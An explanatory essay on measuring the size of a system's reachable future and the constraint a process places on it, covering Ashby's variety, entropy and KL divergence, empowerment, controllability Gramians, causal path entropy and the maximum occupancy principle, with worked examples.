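# Measuring the size of a system's reachable future and the constraint a process puts on it

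## What is a reachable future, and what does it mean to constrain one?

The reachable future of a system is the set of states it can still get to. Water in an open bottle has a large reachable future, because it may stay where it is, evaporate into the room, or spill and end up almost anywhere. Capping the bottle removes nearly all of those outcomes, because the water can then only move around inside it. *Defining optimization*, a web page on an unsolved problem in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), uses this as the standard example of a tiny change that makes a future much smaller.

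*Optimization*, a short guide from the research group Dovetail, describes optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of the state space. A bottle cap does this to the water in the bottle. Yet hardly anybody would call the cap an optimizer, as Daniel Filan points out in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, using an example that owes much to Abram Demski. A definition of optimization therefore needs something more than a reduction in the possible futures.

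### States, dynamics and the reachable set

A state describes the system at one moment in enough detail to determine, together with any outside influences, what can happen next. The state space is the set of all states the model allows. A light switch has two states, while a state of the water might list the position and speed of every droplet. The dynamics are the rule that leads from the state at one moment to the state at the next, and the horizon is how far ahead one looks, in steps or units of time.

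With these in hand the reachable set is easy to state. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) gives the usual engineering definition: all the states a system can reach from its initial configuration, under all possible inputs, within a specified time. *A Set-Based Approach for Robust Control Co-Design* (2023) builds the set one step at a time. Take the set R(0) of possible starting states, apply the dynamics f to each of them under each permitted disturbance v, collect the results, and repeat. For a system whose design stays fixed, that is

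R(k+1) = { f(x, v) : x in R(k), v in V },

where V is the set of permitted disturbances.

The size of a reachable set means very little without a stated horizon. For example, a token starts on square 0 of a long strip of numbered squares, and at each step it can stay put or move one square left or right. Its reachable set has three squares at horizon 1, five at horizon 2, and 2k + 1 at horizon k. If walls leave only squares −1, 0 and 1 open, they change nothing at horizon 1, but at horizon 10 they cut the reachable set from twenty-one squares to three. Similarly, the open and the capped bottle have nearly the same future over the next second if nobody touches the table, but not over the next month.

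Two further conditions belong in the statement. The first is whether to count the states possible exactly at the horizon or at any time up to it, a distinction that *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) draws between a time point and a time interval. A token that has to move at every step can be on −2, 0 or 2 after exactly two steps, but it can be on any of the five squares from −2 to 2 at some time up to then. The second is which disturbances the model permits. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) treats disturbances as a set of possibilities without probabilities, so a one-in-a-million knock to the table enlarges the water's reachable future as much as a daily one. This is useful for proving that a machine never enters a forbidden region, but less useful for predicting what will probably happen.

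### Why there is more than one future

A real machine is in only one state at a time. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby raised this objection to his own use of sets of states. He answered that such a set may describe many copies of a machine, one machine on many occasions, or a single machine whose state we don't know.

At least three things can give a system more than one possible future: uncertainty about where it starts, noise, and choice. In the first case, the token never moves, but nobody has looked to see whether it is on −1, 0 or 1. In the second, it starts on 0 and a die roll decides whether it goes left, goes right or stays. In the third, a player decides instead. After one step, the set of possible squares, and therefore its size, is the same in all three cases. Looking at the strip beforehand removes the uncertainty in the first case but not the noise in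 the second, and only in the third does anyone choose the square.

Uncertainty about the start also has a peculiarity of its own, which is that it cannot grow by itself. Under a fixed rule each state has exactly one successor. Two states can therefore merge, but one can never split. Ashby's example is a rule that turns A into B, B into C, and C into C: a collection containing all three letters has two after one step and only C after the next. He also imagined a message that reaches a prisoner through the temperature of a cup of coffee, hot, tepid or cold. Let the cup stand for a while and it can only be tepid or cold, and later only cold, so the message fades. For the number of possible states to rise, noise or choice has to come in from somewhere. (This holds for exact states. If one lumps neighbouring states together, two starts that looked alike may drift apart, and the number of lumps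 can go up under a perfectly fixed rule.)

Noise and choice are harder to tell apart in the mathematics, since the same symbol often covers both. In *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems*, the input may be a control action or a disturbance, depending on the application. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020) combines the controls a machine's motors permit, the possible values of an unknown parameter, and outside disturbances, and computes one set that contains every resulting state. That set is right for a safety guarantee, but it doesn't show how much anyone can decide, because a drone in a gale has a huge set of reachable states whether or not its rudder works.

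*Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* works backwards from a target to distinguish two sets of states. The first contains the states from which the system will reach the target whatever the input. The second contains the states from which some input can steer the system into the target despite the worst disturbance. The target is typically something to avoid in the first case and a goal in the second.

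### Variety and constraint

Ashby called the size of a set of possibilities its variety. He used the word for either the number of distinct elements in the set or the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits, depending on the context. A row of twelve letters made up of a's, b's and c's has a variety of three, and a pack of 52 cards has a variety of 5.7 bits.

Constraint is then a relation between two sets, and it exists when the variety under one condition is smaller than the variety under another. Ashby illustrated it with British traffic lights, which have a red, a yellow and a green lamp. If each lamp could be on or off independently, there would be eight combinations, but the lights use only four: red, red with yellow, green, and yellow. Eight combinations are 3 bits of variety and four are 2, so the constraint is 1 bit. Watching a single lamp would not reveal this constraint, because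 each lamp is on at some times and off at others, and the constraint is entirely in which lamps are on together.

Ashby gave no formula for this. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *Constraint*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, supply one:

C = Vmax − V,

where Vmax is the largest variety the system could have and V the variety it does have. Their own example is a berry that is either small and green or large and red. Counted separately, size and colour make two bits. The berry has only one, since either property settles the other.

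The constraint in this formula depends on Vmax, the total variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary entry *Constraint* notes that the observer's choice of variables fixes this total. Adding a fourth, unconnected lamp to the traffic lights raises the number of conceivable combinations to sixteen, but still only four are used, so the constraint rises to two bits without any change in the signals. Ashby's wording is safer here because it allows any two conditions to be compared. For the bottle, the sensible comparison is the same bottle without its cap, over the same horizon and with the same knocks permitted, rather than every conceivable arrangement of the water. Such a comparison case is a baseline. The constraint a process puts on a future is the variety of that future in the baseline minus its variety when the process acts. For the walled token at horizon 10, that is log₂ 21 − log₂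 3, or 2.8 bits.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory, Claude Shannon gave three reasons to use the logarithm of the number of possibilities instead of a plain count, such as twenty-one squares becoming three. First, quantities that engineers care about tend to grow with the logarithm. For example, adding a relay (a two-position switch) doubles the number of states and adds one to the base-2 logarithm. Second, the logarithm fits the intuition that two punched cards hold twice as much as one. Third, it makes the algebra simpler.

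All of these rely on the fact that independent possibilities multiply, so their logarithms add. Ashby gives the example of a farmer who can distinguish eight breeds of chick but not their sex, and his wife, who can distinguish their sex but not their breed. Together they distinguish sixteen classes, or 3 bits plus 1. Logarithms are also convenient for measuring constraint because a difference between them corresponds to a ratio, so each bit of constraint means that the reachable future has halved. However, this measure doesn't show absolute numbers. A cut from eight states to four and a cut from a million to half a million both count as one bit.

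Constraints on this scale range from slight to nearly total. Ashby illustrates this with two rules for lining up a squad of soldiers. The first forbids any man to stand next to another who shares his birthday, which rules out few arrangements. The second forbids any man to stand to the left of a taller one, which reduces the possible orders of ten men of different heights from 3,628,800 to one, a constraint of 21.8 bits.

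The definition does not refer to a cause. Ashby said explicitly that a statement about independence or constraint concerns what occurs within a set, and need not mention what brought it about. He counted every law of nature as a constraint, and a chair as well, because four loose legs have twenty-four degrees of freedom between them and the legs of an assembled chair have six. This breadth is useful to a general science of machines, but it also causes the problem with the bottle, because the constraints imposed by a screw cap, a law of physics and a skilled controller can all be the same size in bits.

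### When some states are likelier than others

A count gives a state that turns up once a year the same weight as one that turns up every second. Entropy takes the probabilities into account. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rare outcomes carry more, and the entropy of a random variable X is the average over its outcomes:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

*A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) uses the example of drawing marbles from an urn. The marble is blue half the time, gray a quarter of the time, and yellow or green an eighth of the time each. These outcomes carry 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and their weighted average, the entropy, is 1.75 bits. If the four colours were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits, which is the variety of four outcomes. Shannon showed that equal probabilities always give the maximum entropy, so entropy never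 exceeds variety. Pinkard and Waller call the difference redundancy, which is 0.25 bits here. It is the probabilistic counterpart of Heylighen and Joslyn's C.

Ashby supposed that the traffic lights stay on red for 25 seconds, red with yellow for 5, green for 25 and yellow for 5. For a motorist who arrives at a random moment, the entropy is then 1.65 bits (Ashby rounded his probabilities and got 1.63), compared with 2 bits when the four states are simply counted. Relative to eight equally likely combinations, the constraint is 1.35 bits instead of 1, and the extra 0.35 bits comes entirely from the states' unequal durations.

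A difference of entropies compares how spread out two distributions are. It cannot register that they sit in different places. A coin that lands heads three times in four and a coin that lands tails three times in four have the same entropy, 0.81 bits, though a gambler would care a good deal which one was in play. The KL divergence, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, picks this up. In the form for separate outcomes (the entry *Kullback–Leibler information* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* also has one for continuous quantities) it is

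D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ ( p(x)/q(x) ).

For the two coins, D(P‖Q) is 0.79 bits, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If P gives probability 1/4 to each of the four traffic signals in use and Q gives 1/8 to each of the eight combinations, D(P‖Q) is exactly one bit, the same as Ashby's constraint. This agreement depends on Q being uniform. The order of P and Q also matters. Here D(Q‖P) is infinite because Q gives positive probability to combinations that P rules out. Many books call D(P‖Q) relative entropy, but Shannon had already used that name for the ratio of an entropy to its maximum.

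Mutual information concerns two variables at once. It is the number of bits by which knowledge of one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy X still has, on average, once one knows Y. Pinkard and Waller swap their marbles for objects in four equally common colours and four shapes, and photograph them in black and white. If the shape rules out two of the four colours, uncertainty about colour falls from 2 bits to 1, and the mutual information is 1 bit. It would be 2 bits if each shape came in a single colour, and 0 if shape and colour had nothing to do with each other.

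If half of the berries are ripe, size gives one bit of information about colour, which is also the constraint that Heylighen and Joslyn found. The two figures match because mutual information is a constraint measured against a baseline of independence. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) defines it as the KL divergence of the actual joint distribution from the one in which the two variables vary independently.

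A channel is anything that turns inputs into outputs, with or without noise, and how much information gets through depends partly on which inputs the sender uses. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case, the largest mutual information that any distribution over the inputs can produce. Shannon's example sends 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and one in a hundred arrives wrong. One might guess that 990 bits a second get through. The answer is 919, because the receiver does not know which digits are the wrong ones, and that uncertainty costs 0.081 bits per digit. Suppose instead that half the digits were wrong: a naive count would credit the line with 500 bits a second, when the receiver might as well toss a coin. For errors of probability p that strike both digits alike, the formula in Mouloua and Mohamed (2025), in *Foundations of information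 theory for coding theory*, is

capacity = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which gives 0.919 bits per digit at p = 0.01 and zero at p = ½.

Capacity also distinguishes two of the cases that looked alike on the strip of squares. Here the input is the player's move and the output is the token's next square. If the token goes where the player puts it, the capacity is log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. If the die determines the next square regardless of the player's move, the capacity is zero, although the reachable set still has three squares. The capacity from an agent's possible actions to its later states is called empowerment.

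## How is the size of a reachable future computed?

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when each action has exactly one outcome, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Reachable states can also be counted in a system without an agent, as long as it has separate states and a known list of possible moves.

### Counting state by state

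The usual method is a breadth-first search, which builds up the reachable set one step at a time and lists each state only once. For example, suppose a token on an endless grid can move one cell north, east, south or west, or stay where it is, at each step. The list grows from 1 cell to 5, 13, 25, 41 and, after five steps, 61, which is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits. After n steps, it contains 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. If the token starts in a corner instead, where a move into either wall leaves it in place, it can reach only 21 cells in five steps, or 4.39 bits.

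Salge and colleagues describe the same calculation for a ten-by-ten maze, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Over five steps, the values range from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) in the worst spot to 5.52 bits (46 cells) in the best. Klyubin's group also found that cells with high counts tend to have a short average distance to every other cell in the maze, so a local search can reveal something about the whole layout. This depends on the maze being much the same throughout, because a five-step search cannot detect anything six steps away.

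The count can distinguish good positions from bad ones only if the horizon is neither too short nor too long for the system. A horizon that is too short doesn't reach the walls, as happened on the strip of squares. Salge and colleagues point out that with a horizon of a hundred steps, the agent can get from any cell of the maze to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

The count does not reflect how likely each cell is, how much effort it takes to reach, or how many routes lead to it.

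### The effective number of states

Suppose the token moves at random, with a probability of one fifth for each of its five options. There are then 3,125 equally likely sequences of five moves. Of these, 221 end on the starting cell, but only one ends on the cell five squares north.

The entropy of the final position is 5.07 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives the effective number of states, 33.6. The token's position is as uncertain as if it were equally likely to be on any of about 34 cells. The effective number never exceeds the plain count, because entropy never exceeds variety. Ashby's four traffic signals have an entropy of 1.65 bits, so their effective number is 3.1. For the token in the corner, the effective number is 9.5 cells out of 21, because the walls make it stay in place on many moves and it tends to remain near the start.

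For safety, the plain count of states is still the better guide. If a machine explodes one time in a million and otherwise ends in its normal state, its effective number of states is 1.00001, while the plain count is two.

Computing the effective number also requires a probability for every outcome, and when someone is choosing, there may be no natural probabilities to use. A player who always moves north has an effective number of one, even though they could have reached 61 cells.

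### Volume

Counting fails for a system with continuous states, because even a short stretch of track contains infinitely many positions. The obvious replacement is volume, which has a formula for one large class of systems.

The class consists of linear systems, which engineers write as dx/dt = Ax + Bu. Here x is a list of n numbers that describes the state, u is the control input, and the matrices A and B fix how the state changes by itself and how the input pushes it. A trolley with a mass of one kilogram on a frictionless track is a simple case. Its state is a position and a velocity, and u is the force from a motor. If the force has no limit, the trolley can reach any combination of position and velocity in as short a time as one likes, and the volume is infinite. The calculation therefore needs a budget, and the standard one limits the control energy, meaning the square of the input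 added up over time. (This is not energy in joules.)

The central object is the controllability Gramian, which Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros (2014) define in *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* as

W(T) = ∫ e^(Aτ) B Bᵀ e^(Aᵀτ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to T.

The factor e^(Aτ)B is the effect of a brief unit push, τ seconds after the push. For the trolley, a push that adds one metre per second to the velocity also leaves it τ metres further along, so the factor is the pair (τ, 1). Multiplying and integrating gives

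W(T) = [ T³/3, T²/2 ; T²/2, T ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The least energy that takes the trolley from rest at the origin to a state x is xᵀW⁻¹x. The states within reach of one unit of energy are those for which this number is at most 1, and they form an ellipse, or in higher dimensions an ellipsoid. Its volume is

V = cₙ √(det W),

where cₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, which in two dimensions is π. Sato (2025) states the proportionality to the square root in *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention*. (Summers and colleagues print an n-th root instead, which agrees with it only when n is 2.)

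For the trolley, the determinant is T⁴/3 − T⁴/4 = T⁴/12, so the area is πT²/√12, or about 0.91T². The area is 0.91 after one second and 3.63 after two. Doubling the horizon quadruples the area and adds two bits.

The ellipse is tilted because a trolley that has gone far to the right is usually still moving to the right. A steady push of one newton for one second uses exactly one unit of energy and leaves the trolley half a metre from its start, travelling at one metre per second. Bringing it to rest at the same spot within that second takes three units because the motor must also brake, so that state lies outside the ellipse.

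Volume doesn't capture such differences in direction, since a long, thin ellipse and a circle can have the same area. Summers and colleagues list other summaries of the Gramian that do, including its smallest eigenvalue, which reflects how much energy the hardest direction takes. Volume is also a poor measure when the system can't reach some direction at all. For example, if one signal drives two identical trolleys that start together, they always share a position and a velocity. The pair has a four-dimensional state space but can reach only a two-dimensional slice of it, which has a four-dimensional volume of zero and a logarithm of minus infinity. Summers and colleagues suggest measuring the volume within the slice in that case.

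Sato notes that in large networks the Gramian for a single input is often nearly singular, meaning its determinant is almost zero. Such a network may be controllable in principle, but steering it in some directions would take a prohibitive amount of energy.

### Paths instead of endpoints

So far, two futures have counted as the same if they end in the same state. One can also count the ways of reaching that state. In five steps the token has 3,125 possible action sequences, or 11.6 bits, nearly twice the 5.93 bits of its 61 endpoints. On the open grid each sequence traces a different path, but in the corner the sequences trace only 751 different paths, because moving into a wall leaves the token in place, just as staying does.

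Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, built a theory of behaviour on a measure of this kind. Their causal path entropy takes every path of duration τ that a system might follow from its present state x₀ and computes the entropy over whole paths:

S(x₀, τ) = −k ∫ P(path | x₀) ln P(path | x₀),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result to the units of physics. They then imagined a force that pushes the system in whichever direction raises S fastest, with a strength set by a parameter they called the causal path temperature.

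Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems under this force. A particle in a box moved to the middle, farthest from the walls. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and kept it balanced. In the third simulation, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc fixed inside. In the last, two discs in separate compartments pulled on the two ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach. They compared the last two simulations with tests of tool use and cooperation in animals. Interesting behaviour appeared only if the force was strong compared with the system's own dynamics and the horizon was long enough. For the cart and pole, the horizon had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

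The most damaging objection is mathematical. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, showed that if time runs in steps and the random jolts are equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system is. The total is the same from every starting point, so no direction raises it and the force is zero. For the token on the open grid, each random move adds log₂ 5 bits, so five moves add 11.6 bits from any cell. In continuous time the path entropy is infinite. One can replace it with an entropy relative to some reference motion, but Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify which motion to use.

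They had noted that the force vanishes if the dynamics are the same everywhere, and they relied on the walls to break the symmetry. The dispute is therefore about how walls affect paths. The grid's walls lower the path count from 3,125 to 751 because they merge paths that would otherwise differ. According to Kappen, the walls in the simulations leave the entropy unchanged because they are elastic, so a particle that hits one continues on a mirror image of its old course. Walls that absorbed the particle would change the entropy. Kappen allowed that his argument might not apply to the tool and cooperation puzzles if part of the system was hidden from view, but thought that it did apply to the box and the pole. If so, something other than the path entropy as the paper defines it moved the particle to the middle of its box.

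Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702*, wrote that the theory's main relations had appeared in his own group's work a decade earlier. Inside Science (2013) had reported the theory in *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* as a single equation that could describe intelligence. In the *New Yorker*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected that the physics was made up, since real particles do not behave this way. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) replied in *Stuck in the middle again* that physicists often learn from exploring invented laws. But he agreed that a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's start-up offered little evidence for its claims that the software could trade stocks and reproduce complex human behaviour. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) still uses the measure, treating causal path entropy as the diversity of the options open to an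 agent.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Path entropy as Wissner-Gross and Freer define it mixes the agent's choices with the world's noise. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, keep the two apart. Their maximum occupancy principle holds that an agent acts so as to maximize

V(s) = the expected sum over t of γᵗ [ α H(action) + β H(next state) ].

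The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are in its current state, and the second measures how unpredictable the result is once it has acted. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and the discount γ, a number just below 1, makes the distant future count for less. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that an entropy of this form is the only measure that is smooth, assigns higher values to rarer paths and adds up along a path.

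Because it adds up, one can compute it backwards from the future. With α = 1, β = 0 and no noise, the best achievable value satisfies

V(s) = ln Σ exp( γ V(s′) ),

where the sum runs over the available actions and s′ is the state that each one leads to. If one drops the discount and stops after five steps, this is simply a way of counting paths. It gives ln 3,125 for the open grid and, if moves into a wall are not available, ln 751 for the corner. Dead ends score badly, and death worst of all, since a dead agent has only one thing it can do.

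In their main experiment, the agent lived in four connected rooms, each five cells by five with food in one corner. It lost one unit of energy per step, could store at most 100 units and died at zero. An agent that maximized occupancy stored up energy and travelled through all four rooms. An agent that maximized five-step empowerment moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. When the researchers made movement in one room random, agents with β above zero were drawn to it. The more far-sighted of these agents spent less time there because they could not reliably get food when their actions had no predictable effect.

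The comparison with empowerment is less informative than it looks. Maximum occupancy rewards varied behaviour by definition, so its more varied behaviour is unsurprising. The planning horizons also differed greatly. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, on a five-by-five grid with food sites in two opposite corners and no way to tell from a distance whether either had food. The occupancy agent planned about 100 steps ahead and went back and forth between the corners 13.3 times per thousand steps. The empowerment agent settled around one corner, but it planned only five steps ahead and the other corner was eight steps away. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote acknowledge this limitation and explain that a ten-step horizon would have required too much computation. The experiment therefore mainly compares how far ahead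 each measure can feasibly be computed.

### Growth rates

Over long horizons, how fast the future grows may matter more than its size. The growth rate is the base-2 logarithm of the number of paths, divided by the number of steps, as the horizon becomes very long. On the open grid it is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits per step. Shannon's 1948 paper defined the capacity of a noiseless channel in the same way. If an operator can choose whether to press a button at each step, but can never press it twice in a row, there are 13 permitted sequences of five steps instead of 32, and the long-run growth rate falls from 1 bit per step to 0.69.

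Topological entropy extends this to continuous systems. One fixes a resolution, counts the paths that can be told apart at that resolution, finds how fast the count grows with path length, and then makes the resolution finer and finer. For example, one rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part. The distance between two very close starting points doubles at each step until they can be told apart. The rule's topological entropy is 1 bit per step, even though the rule is deterministic.

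A growth rate does not reflect temporary effects. In a closed room of three cells by three, the token can never reach more than nine cells, yet the number of its paths keeps growing by 1.94 bits per step, and the rate is the same from the corner as from the centre. The corner and the open field of the large grid also have the same rate, because a token that starts in the corner can move away from it. The table compares the growth rate with the other measures of the token's future.

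| Measure, over five steps | Open grid | Corner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable cells | 61 (5.93 bits) | 21 (4.39 bits) | 1.54 bits |
| Effective number of cells, moving at random | 33.6 (5.07 bits) | 9.5 (3.26 bits) | 1.82 bits |
| Distinct paths | 3,125 (11.61 bits) | 751 (9.55 bits) | 2.06 bits |
| Long-run growth rate of paths | 2.32 bits per step | 2.32 bits per step | none |

### What exact counting costs

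The token's reachable future is small enough to list, but most reachable futures are not. A panel of n switches has 2ⁿ states, so ten switches have 1,024 and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A breadth-first search has to record every state it reaches, so on a large panel it soon runs out of memory unless the dynamics confine the panel to a small part of its state space.

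Going through action sequences one by one takes even more computation. A search on the grid records only 61 cells because it merges sequences that end on the same cell. With noise or hidden facts, calculating empowerment generally means working through the sequences separately, and each extra step multiplies their number by the number of actions. In the grid world of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, five steps allow 3,125 sequences and ten steps allow 9,765,625, for every state the agent might be in. Calculating the value in the maximum occupancy principle avoids this because each step of the backward calculation reuses the previous step's result.

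Symbolic search counts the reachable states exactly without listing them one by one. It describes a whole set of states by a logical condition, such as "switch 1 is off", which covers half of the 2³⁰⁰ states. The program applies the dynamics to this condition to get the condition for the next set, then repeats. Programs often store the condition as a binary decision diagram, a flow chart that tests the switches in a fixed order and stores identical branches only once. Some sets have no short description, and for those the diagram can grow exponentially.

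Sampling gives an approximate size by simulating many futures and counting the different states that turn up. The count can be too low but never too high, since every state counted is reachable, and the states it misses are mostly rare ones. On the open grid, a set of a thousand random five-step runs finds about 55 of the 61 cells on average, and misses any given one of the four farthest cells nearly three times in four. Entropy estimates computed directly from the observed frequencies also tend to be too low. Salge and colleagues describe a related shortcut called impoverished empowerment, which keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most and continues from their endpoints, building up a long horizon in stages. In a world without noise, this also gives an underestimate, because it drops some branches that lead to additional states.

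Outer approximation instead overestimates the reachable set by enclosing it in a simple shape, such as a box. The shape is guaranteed to contain every reachable state, but it usually contains some unreachable ones too. The smallest upright box around the trolley's ellipse has about 2.5 times its area, an excess of 1.35 bits, because the box doesn't capture the link between position and velocity. If each step starts from the whole box drawn at the previous step, the excess can build up. A safety proof remains valid despite the excess as long as the box stays clear of the forbidden region.

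The direction of the error matters even more for a constraint, which is the difference between two sizes. If both estimates are too low, their difference can be too large or too small. A low estimate of the size without the process, minus a high estimate of the size with it, gives a lower bound on the bits the process removes. For example, if sampling finds 55 cells on the open grid and a complete search finds 21 in the corner, the walls remove at least 1.39 bits, and the true figure is 1.54.

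## Does the size depend on how the states are described?

The size depends on how the states are described, and a small change of description can reverse a comparison between two futures. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is about to run out of power. If its owner puts it down in the hall, it stops in the hall half the time and in the kitchen half the time. If she puts it down upstairs, it stops in the bedroom three times in four and on the landing otherwise. With rooms as the states, each future has two states, and the entropies are 1 bit downstairs and 0.81 bits upstairs. She then divides the bedroom on her plan into two areas, one by the window and one by the door, and finds that the cleaner stops in them equally often. The upstairs future now has three states and an entropy of 1.56 bits, so it is larger than the downstairs future in both number of states and entropy, although the cleaner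 behaves exactly as before.

Splitting a state into two equally likely halves adds a number of bits equal to the state's probability, here 0.75. A plain count of states rises by one with each split, however unlikely the state.

Ashby described a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. A nearby observer can distinguish 64 combinations (6 bits), but a distant observer can't tell which arm is which, so they can distinguish only 36 (5.2 bits). Ashby concluded that variety is not an intrinsic property of a set, and that one may have to specify the observer's powers of discrimination. The distant observer is coarse-graining, which means treating several detailed states as one.

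### Continuous states

When the state is a position or a speed, the splitting need never stop. A metre of track contains 100 cells of a centimetre (6.64 bits) or 1,000 cells of a millimetre (9.97 bits), and the entropy grows without limit as the cells shrink. Differential entropy avoids the infinity by using a density p(x), the probability per unit of length, in place of separate probabilities:

h(X) = ∫ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)) dx.

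If a trolley is equally likely to be anywhere on a stretch of L metres, the entropy of its position is log₂ L bits. Two metres give 1 bit, one metre gives 0, and half a metre gives −1. The last value is negative only because the stretch is shorter than the unit of length. In centimetres, the same stretch has an entropy of 5.64 bits.

Changing the unit does no harm to a comparison, because it adds the same constant to every entropy. Two metres exceed half a metre by 2 bits in metres and in centimetres alike. An uneven change of coordinates is more serious. Suppose a one-kilogram trolley will be moving at between 0 and 2 metres per second in one future and between 3 and 4 in another, with all speeds in each range equally likely. The entropies are 1 bit and 0 bits. If one describes the trolley by its kinetic energy instead, which is half the square of its speed, they become 0.56 and 1.80 bits,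 and the fast future is now the larger. The rule for changing from a coordinate x to a coordinate y is

h(Y) = h(X) + the average of log₂ |dy/dx|.

For the trolley, dy/dx is the speed itself, so the change to energy stretches the fast range much more than the slow one.

The KL divergence, or relative entropy, is never negative, and it is the same in all coordinates because a change of coordinates rescales both of its densities by the same factor. But measuring the size of a single future with it requires a reference distribution, so a choice of reference replaces the choice of coordinates. If the reference is uniform over speeds from 0 to 4 metres per second, the slow future is 1 bit away from it and the fast one 2 bits, so the fast future looks narrower. If the reference is uniform over the corresponding energies, 0 to 8 joules, the figures are 2.44 and 1.20 bits, and the slow future looks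 narrower.

Some problems have a natural reference. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) uses a system's stationary measure, which the system's dynamics leave unchanged. When measuring the effect of a process, the natural reference is the future without that process. The divergence between the futures with and without the process is the same in any coordinates, but it also changes when the process shifts the future without changing its width, as with the two biased coins.

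### Fixing a resolution or a noise level

The usual remedy is to stop dividing the states at a stated size. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measures of how much an agent learns, and how much control it has, per joule of energy. Before calculating information, they divide continuous quantities into cells of fixed size ε or assume observation noise of that scale. They consider comparisons meaningful only if the coarse-graining or noise, the horizon, the system's boundary and the method of counting energy use are all stated.

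The size depends on how finely the states are divided. On a ruler marked in centimetres, two metres of track contain 200 cells (7.64 bits) and half a metre contains 50 (5.64 bits). In millimetres, the sizes are 10.97 and 8.97 bits. The constraint, which is the difference between the two sizes, is 2 bits on both rulers. On a ruler marked only in metres, the two stretches fill two cells and one cell, so the constraint drops to 1 bit. The constraint therefore depends less on the cell size than the sizes do, provided the cells are small compared with the narrower future.

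Constraints that remove a whole dimension are an exception. A bead that can slide anywhere on a plate one metre square has 10,000 positions at a resolution of a centimetre. A straight groove across the plate reduces these to 100, a constraint of 6.64 bits. At a resolution of a millimetre, the groove reduces a million positions to a thousand, a constraint of 9.97 bits. The constraint keeps growing as the resolution gets finer, so its value in bits is meaningful only if the resolution is stated.

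A noise level is often less arbitrary than a ruler, because it may be a property of the machine. If a trolley's motor is off target by about a centimetre, it can produce only about 200 reliably different positions along two metres, however precisely anyone measures them afterwards. Using noise also resolves the conflict between measuring size in speed and measuring it in energy. A given error in speed corresponds to a larger error in energy when the trolley is moving fast, so the number of distinguishable states is the same in either description.

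### What reversible physics allows

Physics does have a preferred set of coordinates. Mechanics describes a system by the positions and momenta of all its parts, which together define its phase space. Any region of an isolated mechanical system's phase space keeps its volume as the system evolves (Liouville's theorem).

For example, suppose a one-kilogram trolley coasts without friction. It starts between 0 and 1 metre along the track, at a speed between 0 and 1 metre per second. On a plot of position against speed, its possible starting states form a square with an area of 1. Ten seconds later, the states with higher speeds are further along the track, and the square has become a slanted strip 11 metres long. But at any one position the strip covers a range of speeds no wider than 0.1 metres per second, and its area is still 1.

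The same holds for separate states. A reversible rule never sends two different states to the same state, so N possible states always remain N, unlike Ashby's three letters, which merged into C. In *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) likewise show that Gibbs entropy, the physicist's version of differential entropy, doesn't change under the exact dynamics.

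The effect of a bottle cap doesn't show up if we follow the exact state of everything in a perfectly isolated room. If we start from two equally large sets of states, one with the cap on and one with the cap off, both sets still have their original volume at the horizon, so the constraint measured this way is zero bits. Narrowing can appear only if we look at part of the system or coarse-grain it.

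A part can narrow without the whole narrowing. Suppose switch A may be up or down, while switch B is certainly down. A device then swaps their settings. Switch A's possible states fall from two to one, but switch B's rise from one to two, and the pair still has two. Ashby's cooling coffee is similar. The message fades from the cup, but the exact state of the cup and the room together still depends on how hot the coffee was at the start. The difference is now in the motions of countless air molecules, where no prisoner could read it. An interaction can also widen the parts without widening the whole. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) points out that when systems become correlated, the entropy of each can rise while their joint entropy does not.

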